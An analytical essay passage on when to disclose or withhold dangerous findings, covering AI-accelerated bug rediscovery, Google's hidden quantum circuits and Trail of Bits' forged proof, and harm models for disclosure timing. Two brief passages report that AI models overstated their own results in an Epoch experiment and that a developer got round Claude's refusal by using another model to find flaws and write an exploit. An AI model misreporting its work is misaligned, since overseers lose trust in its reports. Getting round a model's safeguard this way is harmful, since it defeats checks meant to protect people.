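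Secrets can also leak, as when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits from the US National Security Agency. According to Herr and colleagues, someone else had already found only one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, so the other four had stayed secret until then. They caution against treating this as a 20 per cent rediscovery rate, since nobody outside the agency knows what else it held.

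### Why AI makes bugs harder to keep secret

The 2017 rates are now largely out of date. In November 2026 two organisations that report many software flaws announced that AI was making rediscovery more likely. Silvanovich, of Project Zero, wrote that language models had increased the risk that several parties, including malicious ones, would find the same bug. Her team was finding several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it had once found a few a year.

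Three days later, the AI company Anthropic reported that rediscovery had become more common in its own work. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old rules assumed two people were unlikely to find the same bug independently. If one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Neither organisation gave a rate to compare with the 2017 figures, but both were confident enough to shorten their disclosure deadlines.

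Faster searching makes it more likely that someone else will find a flaw you have withheld. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that are equally hard to find, and you know of one. If other people find 20 of the flaws in a year, there is a 2 per cent chance that yours is among them. If AI helps them find 200, the chance is 20 per cent.

Some real flaws are easier to find than others, and similar AI models probably tend to notice the same ones, which would make overlap even more common. Ablon and Bogart attributed their low overlap rate to private and public researchers searching in different ways. That explanation will apply less often if both groups use the same few models.

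Silvanovich notes that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do, but not how likely attackers are to discover it. Someone who finds a serious bug therefore can't assume that nobody else has found it.

More people are also searching for flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to online storage. His project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years, then more than 40 in a single month, about 240 times the old rate. Craig-Wood found something that needed attention in about three-quarters of them. The reports show how much more searching a fairly ordinary project can now expect, though not how many people found the same flaw.

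### When a rumour of a bug is enough

An embargo relies on outsiders not knowing where to look. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes his attempt in August 2026 to fix a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. The flaw let a visitor use a crafted web address to reach files outside the folder the site's owner meant to share. The trading firm Jane Street had found it with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and reported it to him privately.

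Before studying the proposed fix in detail, Madhavapeddy asked his AI agents to look for problems in how the code handled file paths. Claude's security restrictions blocked the request, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws. His agent then wrote a working exploit for a test server in under a minute.

Madhavapeddy posted the fix publicly so that other programmers could review it, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that tried the kind of attack the fix was meant to prevent. He concluded that automated programs were scanning public code for security fixes, and that embargoes no longer give defenders much time.

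Madhavapeddy's experiment with the agents is stronger evidence than the requests to his website. The timing of those requests could be a coincidence, because automated scanners often try this well-known kind of attack. In the experiment, an agent with the code and a rough idea of the problem found exploitable flaws that it had not been told about. Madhavapeddy also cites an earlier test in which an agent using GPT-4, a much older model, exploited 87 per cent of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their descriptions and 7 per cent without them.

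Someone holding a bug under embargo should keep its subject secret as well as its details. A question on a public mailing list about how a program reads file paths may now be enough to lead someone else to the bug.

### Google's secret quantum circuits

A recent case in cryptography involved a technique rather than a bug. Bitcoin and Ethereum protect people's money with elliptic-curve cryptography. Each owner has a secret number, k, and a public key, Q, which a computer calculates by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself k times, using a special kind of addition. This is quick, but no ordinary computer can work back from Q to k in a realistic time. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could find k using Shor's algorithm and then spend the owner's money.

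Nobody has built a large enough quantum computer. Researchers estimate how large it would have to be by designing quantum circuits, which are lists of operations for the machine. They count the logical qubits, which serve as the machine's memory and each consist of hundreds of physical qubits. They also count the Toffoli gates, which are operations that largely determine how long the calculation takes.

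In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced two much more efficient circuits in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Google, where most of the team worked, estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run them in minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of physical qubits needed were about 20 times as high.

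Google's team did not publish the circuits. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explained that Google wanted to warn cryptocurrency users without showing attackers how to carry out an attack. Google had discussed the matter with the US government and urged other research teams to do the same. It also wanted to support its figures with evidence, because an unfounded claim that someone could soon break a cryptocurrency might itself damage confidence in it.

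Google's solution was a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has a result without revealing it. For example, a program could add two secret numbers and report that the total is 5. The proof would confirm that the program ran correctly without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's program took a secret circuit as input, simulated it on 9,024 random cases, checked the answers and counted the qubits and gates. An ordinary computer could do this because the circuits used only operations that are easy to simulate.

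### How Trail of Bits forged a proof

Two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits used Google's software to "prove" that it had an even better circuit. Its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original software accepted the proof.

The circuit was not a working quantum design. Google's program did not check that each operation in the secret circuit had a valid type. Trail of Bits wrote operations with invalid type numbers, chosen so that the program carried them out without counting them, which hid nearly 6 million Toffoli gates. Another mistake let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output, which could reset the qubit to zero. Real quantum circuits cannot erase information this way because they have to be reversible.

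Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits emphasised that the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims. But the forgery showed that people who rely on such a proof have to trust the program that checks the secret. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published that program with good instructions.

### Two months of secrecy

On 1 June 2026, about two months after Google's announcement, the French researcher Schrottenloher published circuits of almost the same quality in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. These circuits use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and up to a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

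Schrottenloher's circuits improved the most demanding step, adding two points on the curve, which Shor's algorithm does 28 times. Most of the work in each addition is multiplying and dividing very large numbers. He used a version of Euclid's algorithm that records the steps it takes on one pair of numbers, then replays them on another pair. This takes less memory than working on both pairs at once. He took the idea from an earlier paper on a different problem.

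In the version with fewer qubits, one addition takes about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, compared with 2.7 million in Google's circuit. Looking up stored values adds another 0.2 million each time. The whole attack therefore takes about 28 × (2.4 + 0.2), or 73 million gates, against about 81 million for Google's circuit. Schrottenloher also published his code, as is usual in his field, and did not address Google's arguments for secrecy.

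Gidney (2026) congratulated him the same day in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Craig Gidney, a member of the Google team, had found the improvement about a year earlier and intended to publish it as usual. Others questioned whether publishing was wise, since a quantum computer able to break this cryptography might arrive within years. Gidney considered that unlikely but put the chance above 10 per cent. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and the team did not expect the secret to last the year.

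One reason was that Google had already published much of the answer. Four months before the announcement, in a paper on another quantum algorithm, it had described a way to multiply with less memory. Circuits for different purposes contain many of the same parts, so keeping one design secret would have meant keeping related work secret too. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and combined their ideas.

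Gidney now thinks researchers should publish such results openly. He gives three further reasons why a zero-knowledge proof is a poor way to keep a secret. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, especially in a field as small as quantum computing. Knowing a solution exists also makes it easier to find, because nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. And criminals or governments that want the answer learn from the announcement whom to threaten.

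The attention soon produced better circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved one another's designs. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was 86 per cent below the starting design's and less than half of Google's. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and the contest paper.

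| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest, best score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
| Contest, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The contest's best circuit solved a slightly easier problem, because it received one of the two points as ordinary data. Long and colleagues therefore adapted it for a full attack. The adapted circuit still used fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits, though the teams did not count everything the same way.

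### What the quantum case can show

If Google had published its circuits in March, attackers would have had designs of that quality about two months earlier than they did. The head start would have been almost useless to them, because nobody had a machine that could run the circuits. Defenders also lost little from the secrecy, because they needed to know how urgent it was to replace elliptic-curve cryptography, and Google told them that.

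The case is good evidence that announcing a result while hiding the method can fail quickly, but it is weaker evidence against complete silence. Gidney found his improvement in about mid-2025, and nobody is known to have matched it in the months before the announcement. The useful clue in Google's earlier paper also became public during those months, so the announcement may not fully explain the rapid match. But complete silence would have left defenders planning with outdated estimates.

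Several features of the problem made the secret unusually hard to keep. Google had published exact targets for the number of qubits and gates. Anyone could test a new design on an ordinary computer with a simulator Google had released. Important ideas were already in print, and academic researchers wanted the credit for matching the result. A company's secret method for training an AI model may have none of these features.

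One well-known failure is also weak evidence of how long secrets usually last, because people rarely hear about secrets that nobody discovers. The RAND study is better evidence because it covered a whole collection of exploits, including those that were still secret.

Schrottenloher was not an attacker either, so his paper shows only how soon a skilled academic could find and publish the answer. For attackers who could not have found it themselves, the answer stayed secret until the day he published.

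### Whether AI can rediscover training methods

AI agents helped improve the quantum circuits and are finding many more software bugs, but they did much worse in a recent test on training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published the method, but the agents had not seen the paper.

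In experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that SDPO had produced, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about SDPO, so their results are weaker evidence about independent discovery.

Part of the explanation may be that agents can check some guesses more easily than others. Madhavapeddy's agent could write an exploit and try it on a test server in under a minute, and the contest's agents could test a circuit in a simulator. To learn whether a training method works, an agent has to train a model and compare it with others, which takes longer and costs more. Even then, a method that looks promising on a small model may fail on a large one.

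A training method may stay secret longer than an ordinary bug, even though AI has made both easier to find. Someone with a new finding could ask how much time and money it takes to test one guess. A finding that anyone can test in a minute on a laptop probably won't stay secret for long, but far fewer people can search for one when each attempt takes a week on expensive chips.

The Epoch test is only a small piece of evidence. It used one human method, SDPO, and a model that fails to match it might still rediscover something simpler. Companies have since released stronger models than the ones that scored 15 and 2 per cent. Skilled researchers at rival companies are also looking for secret methods, often with help from the same AI agents, so a method could be rediscovered even if agents working alone would miss it.

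### How soon rivals catch up

The lag between the leading laboratories and their rivals gives another rough idea of the head start. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a similar lag of four to seven months.

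A rival with the same score may have used a different method, so these figures do not show how long any particular method stayed secret. Whether a method stays secret hardly matters to many attackers. A criminal who wants an AI model to find software flaws can download an open-weight model once one can do the job, without knowing how a company trained it.

The lag starts when a closed model comes out, but a company may have used its new method privately for months before that. Publishing the method on the day of its discovery could therefore give it to rivals more than six or seven months sooner. However, the release itself can help rivals catch up, because they can study the model's answers and, with enough of them, use distillation.

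Test scores may also make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are in real attacks. Even so, someone at a laboratory deciding whether to publish a method should not assume that secrecy will keep the resulting ability from attackers for many years. Six months to two years seems a more reasonable first guess for a method that improves general ability. A method with an unusual purpose could stay secret much longer if few people are working on the same problem.

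### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often justify publishing a method by saying that someone else will soon rediscover it. They argue that if another team will release the same method next month, withholding it will delay attackers by only a month and give the other team the credit. Some also argue that their paper adds little to what is already public.

If another team is going to publish the same method in a month, publishing now gives people who would misuse it a head start of only a month, but defenders and other scientists also get it only a month sooner. The decision therefore matters less, but that alone doesn't make publication the better choice.

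Shevlane and Dafoe have a different objection. They think researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard what other teams are likely to publish and instead ask themselves "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They still count the chance that attackers will make the discovery themselves. They exclude only publication by other researchers, because researchers could collectively choose a different rule.

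Suppose ten teams have discovered the same dangerous method, and each has a 20 per cent chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If one team decides never to publish, the chance rises only to 0.8^9, or about 13 per cent, so one team's silence makes little difference by itself. But if all ten adopt a rule that reduces their chance of publishing to 2 per cent each, the chance that the method stays secret for the year is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. If every team rejects the rule because its own silence makes little difference, the method will probably be published within the year.

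The weakness of this reply is that no researcher can choose a rule for the whole field. If the other nine teams ignore the rule, the tenth gives up the credit and the scientific benefits for very little extra secrecy. Google had asked other quantum researchers to withhold their circuits, but Schrottenloher, who had no obligation to follow a norm that one company had proposed, published his two months later.

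A field-wide rule is much more realistic when a few laboratories hold the knowledge and can check whether the others are complying than when hundreds of independent researchers can make the discovery on ordinary computers. When only a few laboratories are involved, a researcher has good reason to contact the others before deciding whether to publish, because their answers could change how long the secret lasts. If a rival's paper is due to appear next week, it is too late for an agreement, and the most useful step is probably to warn the people who will have to defend against the method.

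## Comparing immediate publication with secrecy: a worked calculation

A finder who has estimated how long a finding will stay harmful, and how long it would stay secret, can use both estimates to compare the total harm from publishing everything today with the total harm from telling nobody. The simple model below does this with invented numbers. They can't predict the damage from a real finding, but they help to work out which estimates change the decision and which hardly matter.

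### Adding up the harm

The model has five quantities:

- H is the harm per year once attackers hold the finding, in any unit, such as millions of dollars.
- a is the yearly rate at which harm falls once defenders know of the finding.
- b is the yearly rate at which harm falls anyway, for instance because people replace old systems.
- m is the attackers' rediscovery rate.
- d is how many years attackers use the finding before defenders notice.

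A rate of 0.1 means that roughly a tenth of the remaining harm disappears each year, which gives a half-life of about seven years.

If the finder publishes today, attackers and defenders learn of the finding together. Harm starts at H a year and falls at the rate a, so after t years it has fallen to H × e^(−at) a year. The total is the area under that curve:

H/a

With H = 10 and a = 0.2, the total is 50, as much as five years of harm at the full rate.

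If the finder tells nobody, the harm depends first on whether attackers discover the finding while it is still useful. Suppose they discover it at a rate of m per year and it becomes worthless at a rate of b per year. The probability that they discover it in time is then m/(m+b). If m is 0.5 and b is 0.1, that probability is five in six. In the model the finding loses its value gradually instead of all at once, but the average harm is the same.

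If attackers win, they have d years in which defenders don't know about the finding. Annual harm starts at H and declines only at the slow rate b during that time, so the total harm is H(1−e^(−bd))/b. With H = 10, b = 0.1 and d = 2, the total is 18.1, slightly less than the 20 that two years at the full rate would cause.

After d years the defenders notice. Harm has by then fallen to a fraction e^(−bd) of its original rate, or 82 per cent in this example. From then on it falls at the rate a, just as it would have after publication, which adds e^(−bd)H/a, or 40.9. The expected harm from withholding is therefore

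[m/(m+b)] × [H(1−e^(−bd))/b + e^(−bd)H/a]

In the example this is five-sixths of 59.1, or 49.2, so publishing and withholding cause almost the same harm. Secrecy helps if the finding becomes worthless before attackers discover it, but does harm if they discover it while nobody is watching for them.

### Three invented findings

Suppose H is 10 and b is 0.1 for each of three findings. For an ordinary bug, a is 2.77, which gives a half-life of three months. This is close to the slower patching times researchers have measured. Attackers use the bug for half a year before anyone notices.

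The next finding is a technique that defenders can counter, such as voice imitation, which companies can guard against by calling the person back. Companies change their procedures slowly, so a is 0.2, and attackers have two years before anyone notices.

The last is a technique with no useful defence. Knowing about it doesn't help defenders, so publication doesn't make harm fall any faster. This means a and b are both 0.1, so the value of d makes no difference.

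The table gives the harm for three rediscovery rates. Attackers take an average of 20 years to find the secret when m is 0.05, two years when it is 0.5, and two months when it is 6. The last column gives the rediscovery rate at which publishing and withholding do equal harm.

| Finding | Published now | Withheld, m = 0.05 | Withheld, m = 0.5 | Withheld, m = 6 | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
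| Bug | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 0.08 |
| Technique that defenders can use | 50 | 19.7 | 49.2 | 58.1 | 0.55 |
| Technique with no useful defence | 100 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 98.4 | None |

Publishing the bug is better unless attackers are very unlikely to find it. The break-even discovery rate of 0.08 corresponds to a chance of about 7 per cent a year, which is within the range of 6 to 13 per cent estimated from the RAND data for one group's exploits. On those figures, the choice would have been close in 2017, but publication is now clearly better if AI has raised the discovery rate as much as recent reports suggest.

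Publishing the technique that defenders can use is better only if attackers would otherwise find it within about two years on average. Withholding the technique with no useful defence always does less harm than publishing it, but the difference is very small if attackers are about to find it anyway.

The break-even rate is

b² / [(a−b)(1−e^(−bd))]

H does not appear in this formula, so a finding that does ten times as much harm doesn't by itself favour secrecy, although it makes a mistake ten times as harmful. The difference between a and b matters a great deal because it measures how much defenders gain from knowing about the finding.

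The result also depends on how soon defenders notice attacks that use the bug. If they noticed after 18 days instead of six months, the break-even rate would rise from 0.08 to about 0.75, and withholding would do slightly less harm than immediate publication at m = 0.5. A finder who knows that defenders watch a system closely therefore has less reason to publish immediately.

Both options are extreme, and for a real bug coordinated disclosure can do less harm than either.

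### What permanence changes

The model supports secrecy for permanent knowledge only in some cases, even though a finding that lasts longer does more harm in total.

If harm from the technique with no useful defence falls by only 2 per cent a year instead of 10, publishing now does 500 units of harm instead of 100. At m = 0.5, withholding does 481. The total harm from publishing is five times as large, but the extra harm compared with withholding rises only from 16.7 to 19.2 units.

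That extra harm is H/(m+b). It can't exceed H/m, the yearly harm multiplied by the attackers' average head start, however permanent the finding is. With a two-year head start, the limit is 20 units.

Permanence matters much more if the finding would stay secret for a long time without publication. At m = 0.05, the same change from 10 per cent to 2 per cent raises the extra harm from 67 to 143. Permanence should therefore worry a finder most when the method is unusual and few other people are looking for it.

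Permanence can favour publishing the technique that defenders can use. Suppose it too would lose only 2 per cent of its harm a year if nobody knew of it, while defenders who knew could still reduce the harm by 20 per cent a year. Publishing would still do 50 units of harm, but withholding at m = 0.5 would do 65 instead of 49.2. If a finding does not become harmless by itself, attackers will probably get it eventually, so defenders may as well start early.

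Permanence therefore raises the stakes, while the better choice depends on rediscovery and on whether publication speeds up defence.

### Adding follow-up work

Other researchers may improve a published technique, as they did with LoRA and GRPO. Suppose follow-up work adds 5 per cent a year to the yearly harm from the technique with no useful defence, while the original causes still reduce it by 10 per cent. Harm then falls at a net rate of 0.05, and publishing does 200 units of harm (10/0.05).

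If follow-up work begins when attackers get the technique, withholding at m = 0.5 causes harm of 166.7, five-sixths of the 200 caused by publishing. The extra harm from publishing doubles, from 16.7 to 33.3.

This estimate may still be too low, because attackers who make a discovery themselves have reasons to keep it quiet. A published paper can attract thousands of people who mean no harm but whose improvements attackers can use. If nobody improved the technique until defenders noticed it two years later, withholding would do 152 units of harm and the difference would be 48.

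The model fails if follow-up work increases the yearly harm faster than it naturally declines. If improvements add 15 per cent a year and the natural decline is still 10 per cent, the harm grows every year and its total is infinite. The total for withholding is also infinite, since attackers may eventually find the technique. The difference between two infinite totals is undefined, so the finder has to choose an end date for the calculation.

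The choice of date makes a big difference, as the same example shows with m = 0.5:

| Years counted | Published now | Withheld | Extra harm from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | 87 | 43 |
| 20 | 344 | 252 | 92 |
| 30 | 696 | 523 | 174 |

A reasonable limit is the time by which the finder expects a better method or a new defence to have made the original paper irrelevant. That time is uncertain, so it helps to try at least two limits. If publishing looks good over five years but terrible over 20, the finder should consider whether growth could continue that long, since most exponential growth doesn't.

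### The value of waiting

The model so far treats secrecy as a permanent choice, but a finder who withholds something today can still publish it next year, while publication can't be undone. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when deciding whether to build on wild land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development whose future benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic version. A landowner can develop the land now or wait until a second period, when the uncertainty has been resolved. Waiting lets the landowner choose whichever use then turns out better, a choice that developing now removes.

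Choosing after learning the facts gives, on average, a result at least as good as making the best choice beforehand based on averages. Fisher calls the difference option value and shows that it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, because it comes only from being able to act on what one learns.

Suppose a researcher thinks that publishing a finding has equal chances of being worth +40, because defenders will use it, and −30, because they can't. A finding that stays secret is worth 0. Publishing now is worth

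0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−30) = 5

which looks better than secrecy. But suppose that a year of tests would settle whether the defence works, and that publishing a year late would cut the gain from 40 to 30. The researcher would then publish only if the news was good:

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15

Waiting is worth 10 more than publishing now, although it gives up a quarter of the possible gain. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise defines the value of waiting as its advantage over the best choice someone could commit to today.

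The whole advantage of waiting comes from learning. If the researcher waited a year and learned nothing, publishing at the end of it would have equal chances of +30 and −30, for an average value of zero. The OECD makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve. A researcher who delays therefore needs a question to answer in that time, such as whether banks can introduce a callback or whether an attack works on other models.

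Waiting is also risky, because an attacker could find or steal the secret during the year while defenders know nothing about it. Suppose that outcome is worth −30 whether or not the defence works. If its probability is L, waiting is worth 15 − 45L, which is better than publishing now only if L is below about 22 per cent. At m = 0.05, L is only 5 per cent, so waiting is still much better. At m = 0.5, L is 39 per cent, and waiting is worth about −3.

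The OECD describes a similar difficulty with climate change. Governments might want to wait for better science before spending money they can't get back, but warming continues while they wait, and some of its damage is irreversible too. Similarly, attackers may steal data through a bug while its finder is still deciding whether to publish.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay can mean missing opportunities. For example, someone who finds a weakness in a proposed standard can do more good before the standard is final than a year afterwards.

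There is little evidence on how large option values usually are. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more exceeded 75 per cent of what people would pay on average. Someone deciding whether to publish should probably improve the rough estimates of harm and benefit before calculating the value of waiting.

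### How the formal models compare

Economists, lawyers and political scientists have built more detailed models of disclosure, each of which changes an assumption in the simple calculation.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long the embargo on a software flaw should last. In its model, the vendor decides when to patch, and typically patches later than is best for society because its customers bear part of the loss. A shorter embargo can make the vendor patch sooner. The rate *a* therefore depends partly on the disclosure policy, whereas the simple calculation treats it as a fixed property of the bug.

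This is a strong argument for deadlines on bugs, but it doesn't carry over to most techniques, which have no vendor to hurry.

Swire, a law professor, was more interested in why soldiers and programmers disagree about secrecy. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and gave a name to each combination of answers. His four categories correspond quite well to the corners of the table of invented findings:

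| Swire's category | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Nearest invented finding | Published now | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | Bug, m = 6 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| Military | High | Low | No useful defence, m = 0.05 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Information sharing | High | High | Bug, m = 0.05 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Public domain | Low | Low | No useful defence, m = 6 | 100 | 98.4 |

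The numbers come from the simple calculation, whereas Swire ranked the effects only as high or low, which is why a blog post, Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), called his model "semi-mathematical". Rankings are enough for the open source and military cases, where one choice is clearly better, but not for the information sharing case, where both effects are large and the answer depends on their exact size.

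Swire's best contribution is explaining why attackers know much more in some fields than in others. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he imagined a homeowner who digs a pit in the garden path and covers it with leaves. The pit may well catch the first burglar, but if that burglar escapes or warns friends, it is useless from then on unless the owner keeps digging new ones elsewhere.

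Most attacks on computers are like the later burglaries. An attacker can buy a copy of a popular program, try thousands of tricks on it in private, and tell other people which ones work. These easy, repeated attempts raise m in the simple calculation. The same is true of an AI model that people can download, since an attacker can test it as often as they like without the developer noticing. A military base, by contrast, may face only one serious attack, so its defenders gain more from secrecy.

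In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010) studied a government deciding whether to release information that terrorists might use. They distinguished general information, which helps people find unknown weaknesses, from information about a known weakness in a particular target.

The government and its outside experts look for weaknesses to fix, while terrorists look for weaknesses to attack. Releasing general information speeds up both searches, so the result depends on who makes better use of it. For example, two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to study the US border system, and found that terrorists could avoid recognition by reducing the quality of their fingerprints. They also found that checking more fingers when the prints were poor solved the problem, even if terrorists knew exactly how the system operated.

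A training method is closer to general information than to a known weakness, because people can use it to search for many different things. The simple calculation handles this badly because it has one rate for how quickly attackers discover one finding, and leaves out how much faster both sides might make other discoveries afterwards.

For a known weakness, Shapiro and Siegel derive a rule similar to the break-even rate. Publication makes terrorists more likely to know about the target but often makes an attack less likely to succeed. The government should publish if the chance that terrorists already know is above a threshold, which is lower when publication improves the defence a lot.

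They suggest judging that chance by asking how easily an outsider could observe the weakness. Anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals close to the US Capitol. But if airport swabs missed a certain kind of explosive, terrorists would need a lot of research to find out, so the government should keep quiet about it. A finder could apply the same test to an AI system by asking whether an ordinary user might stumble on the weakness.

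The simple calculation also leaves out harm that shifts from one target to another. Shapiro and Siegel allow for several targets, and better protection at one site may send terrorists to another. Similarly, if companies stop accepting voices as proof of identity, criminals may go back to forged emails, and some of the harm that publication appears to prevent will happen by email instead.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. It concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. This result agrees with the simple calculation, in which publishing the bug does less harm than secrecy only above a certain rediscovery rate. The agreement is reassuring but is not independent evidence, because both models are based on the assumption that secrecy protects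 people only until an attacker finds the flaw.

### Benefits and attackers that the calculation leaves out

The simple calculation counts only harm from attacks and leaves out the wider benefits of openness. At m = 0.5, publishing the technique with no useful defence does 16.7 units more harm than withholding it, so publishing would still be worthwhile if those benefits exceeded 16.7 units.

The calculation also leaves out people who cause harm by accident. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a text generator that produces abusive language unprompted. A delay can help here in a way it can't against a determined attacker, because the researchers can correct the program before they release it.

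A more serious simplification is treating all attackers as alike. In the model, a rediscovery does as much harm per year as publication, but a rediscovery may give the finding to a single skilled group, whereas publication gives it to everyone who can apply it.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of their potential targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. This supports the idea that the harm a finding does depends on how it becomes known as well as when.

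Suppose that attackers who rediscover a finding do only 3 units of harm a year while they keep it to themselves, and that harm rises to the usual level when defenders notice and everyone else learns of it. The results change a lot:

| Finding | Published now | Withheld, m = 0.05 | Withheld, m = 0.5 | Withheld, m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 3.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Technique that defenders can use | 50 | 15.5 | 38.6 | 45.6 |

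Publishing the bug is still better at the two higher rates, although its break-even rate has risen from 0.08 to 0.28. Withholding the technique that defenders can use is now better however quickly attackers rediscover it. Secret use by attackers does so little harm that it is worth tolerating to delay everyone having the technique.

Of all the changes to the model, this one weakens the argument for publishing techniques the most. The change is justified only if the strongest attackers do a small part of the harm. If the main danger is a hostile government that would find the method first and use it against hospitals, the original table is closer to the truth. A finder should therefore try to identify the people who would cause most of the harm, and estimate m for them.

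### When any one researcher can publish

Even a perfect calculation would leave a problem if several researchers had the same finding, because any one of them could end the secrecy. The researcher most optimistic about what publication would achieve is the most likely to publish.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any member of a group can take an action alone, it will happen more often than it should, even if everyone in the group wants only the common good. They called this the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016) began *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with the similar winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

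Suppose the true value of publishing a finding is −10, and ten researchers estimate it independently. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10, so about one researcher in six will wrongly think that publication does more good than harm. If anyone who thinks so publishes, the chance of publication is 16 per cent with one researcher and 82 per cent with ten. The highest of the ten estimates will average about +5.

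*The Unilateralist's Curse* proposes a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to what the rest of the group thinks before acting alone. Researchers can apply it by taking a majority vote, or by each requiring a higher estimate of a finding's value before publishing. The table compares these rules for a harmful finding worth −10 and a useful one worth +10.

| Rule for ten researchers | Chance that a harmful finding comes out | Chance that a useful finding comes out |
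|---|---|---|
| Each publishes if their own estimate is above 0 | 82% | Nearly 100% |
| Each publishes if their own estimate is above 20 | 1% | 82% |
| They publish if at least six estimates are above 0 | 0.2% | 99% |

The vote works best in this example, but it needs ten people who know about one another and whose mistakes are independent. Researchers in one field read the same papers and often share enthusiasms, so six of them may well make the same mistake. They also have to discuss the secret to vote on it, which makes a leak more likely.

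Researchers can each adopt a higher threshold without discussing it with one another. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it is a mistake to treat the curse as a flaw in every group whose members act alone, because rational members can allow for it. The second rule in the table allows for it quite well. But the right threshold depends on how many other people have the finding, and a researcher may not know whether that is one or 50. A lone finder who used the threshold of 20 would publish a useful finding only 16 per cent of the time.

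*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience doesn't clearly support their own principle. Some valuable disclosures have come from people whose colleagues wanted silence. For example, locksmiths would probably have voted against publishing the master-key attack, but they had a commercial interest in the outcome as well as knowledge of locks.

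The curse is still a good reason for a researcher to be suspicious of being the only person who wants to publish, and to ask the others why they have kept quiet. They may know that the proposed defence doesn't work, in which case the researcher's estimate of a was too high. Or they may not want to deal with a vendor, which is no reason for anyone else to stay silent.

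## Setting the publication date and deciding what to release

A finder who rejects both immediate publication and permanent secrecy needs to choose a publication date. An embargo should continue as long as another day of preparation prevents more harm than the added risk of rediscovery is expected to cause.

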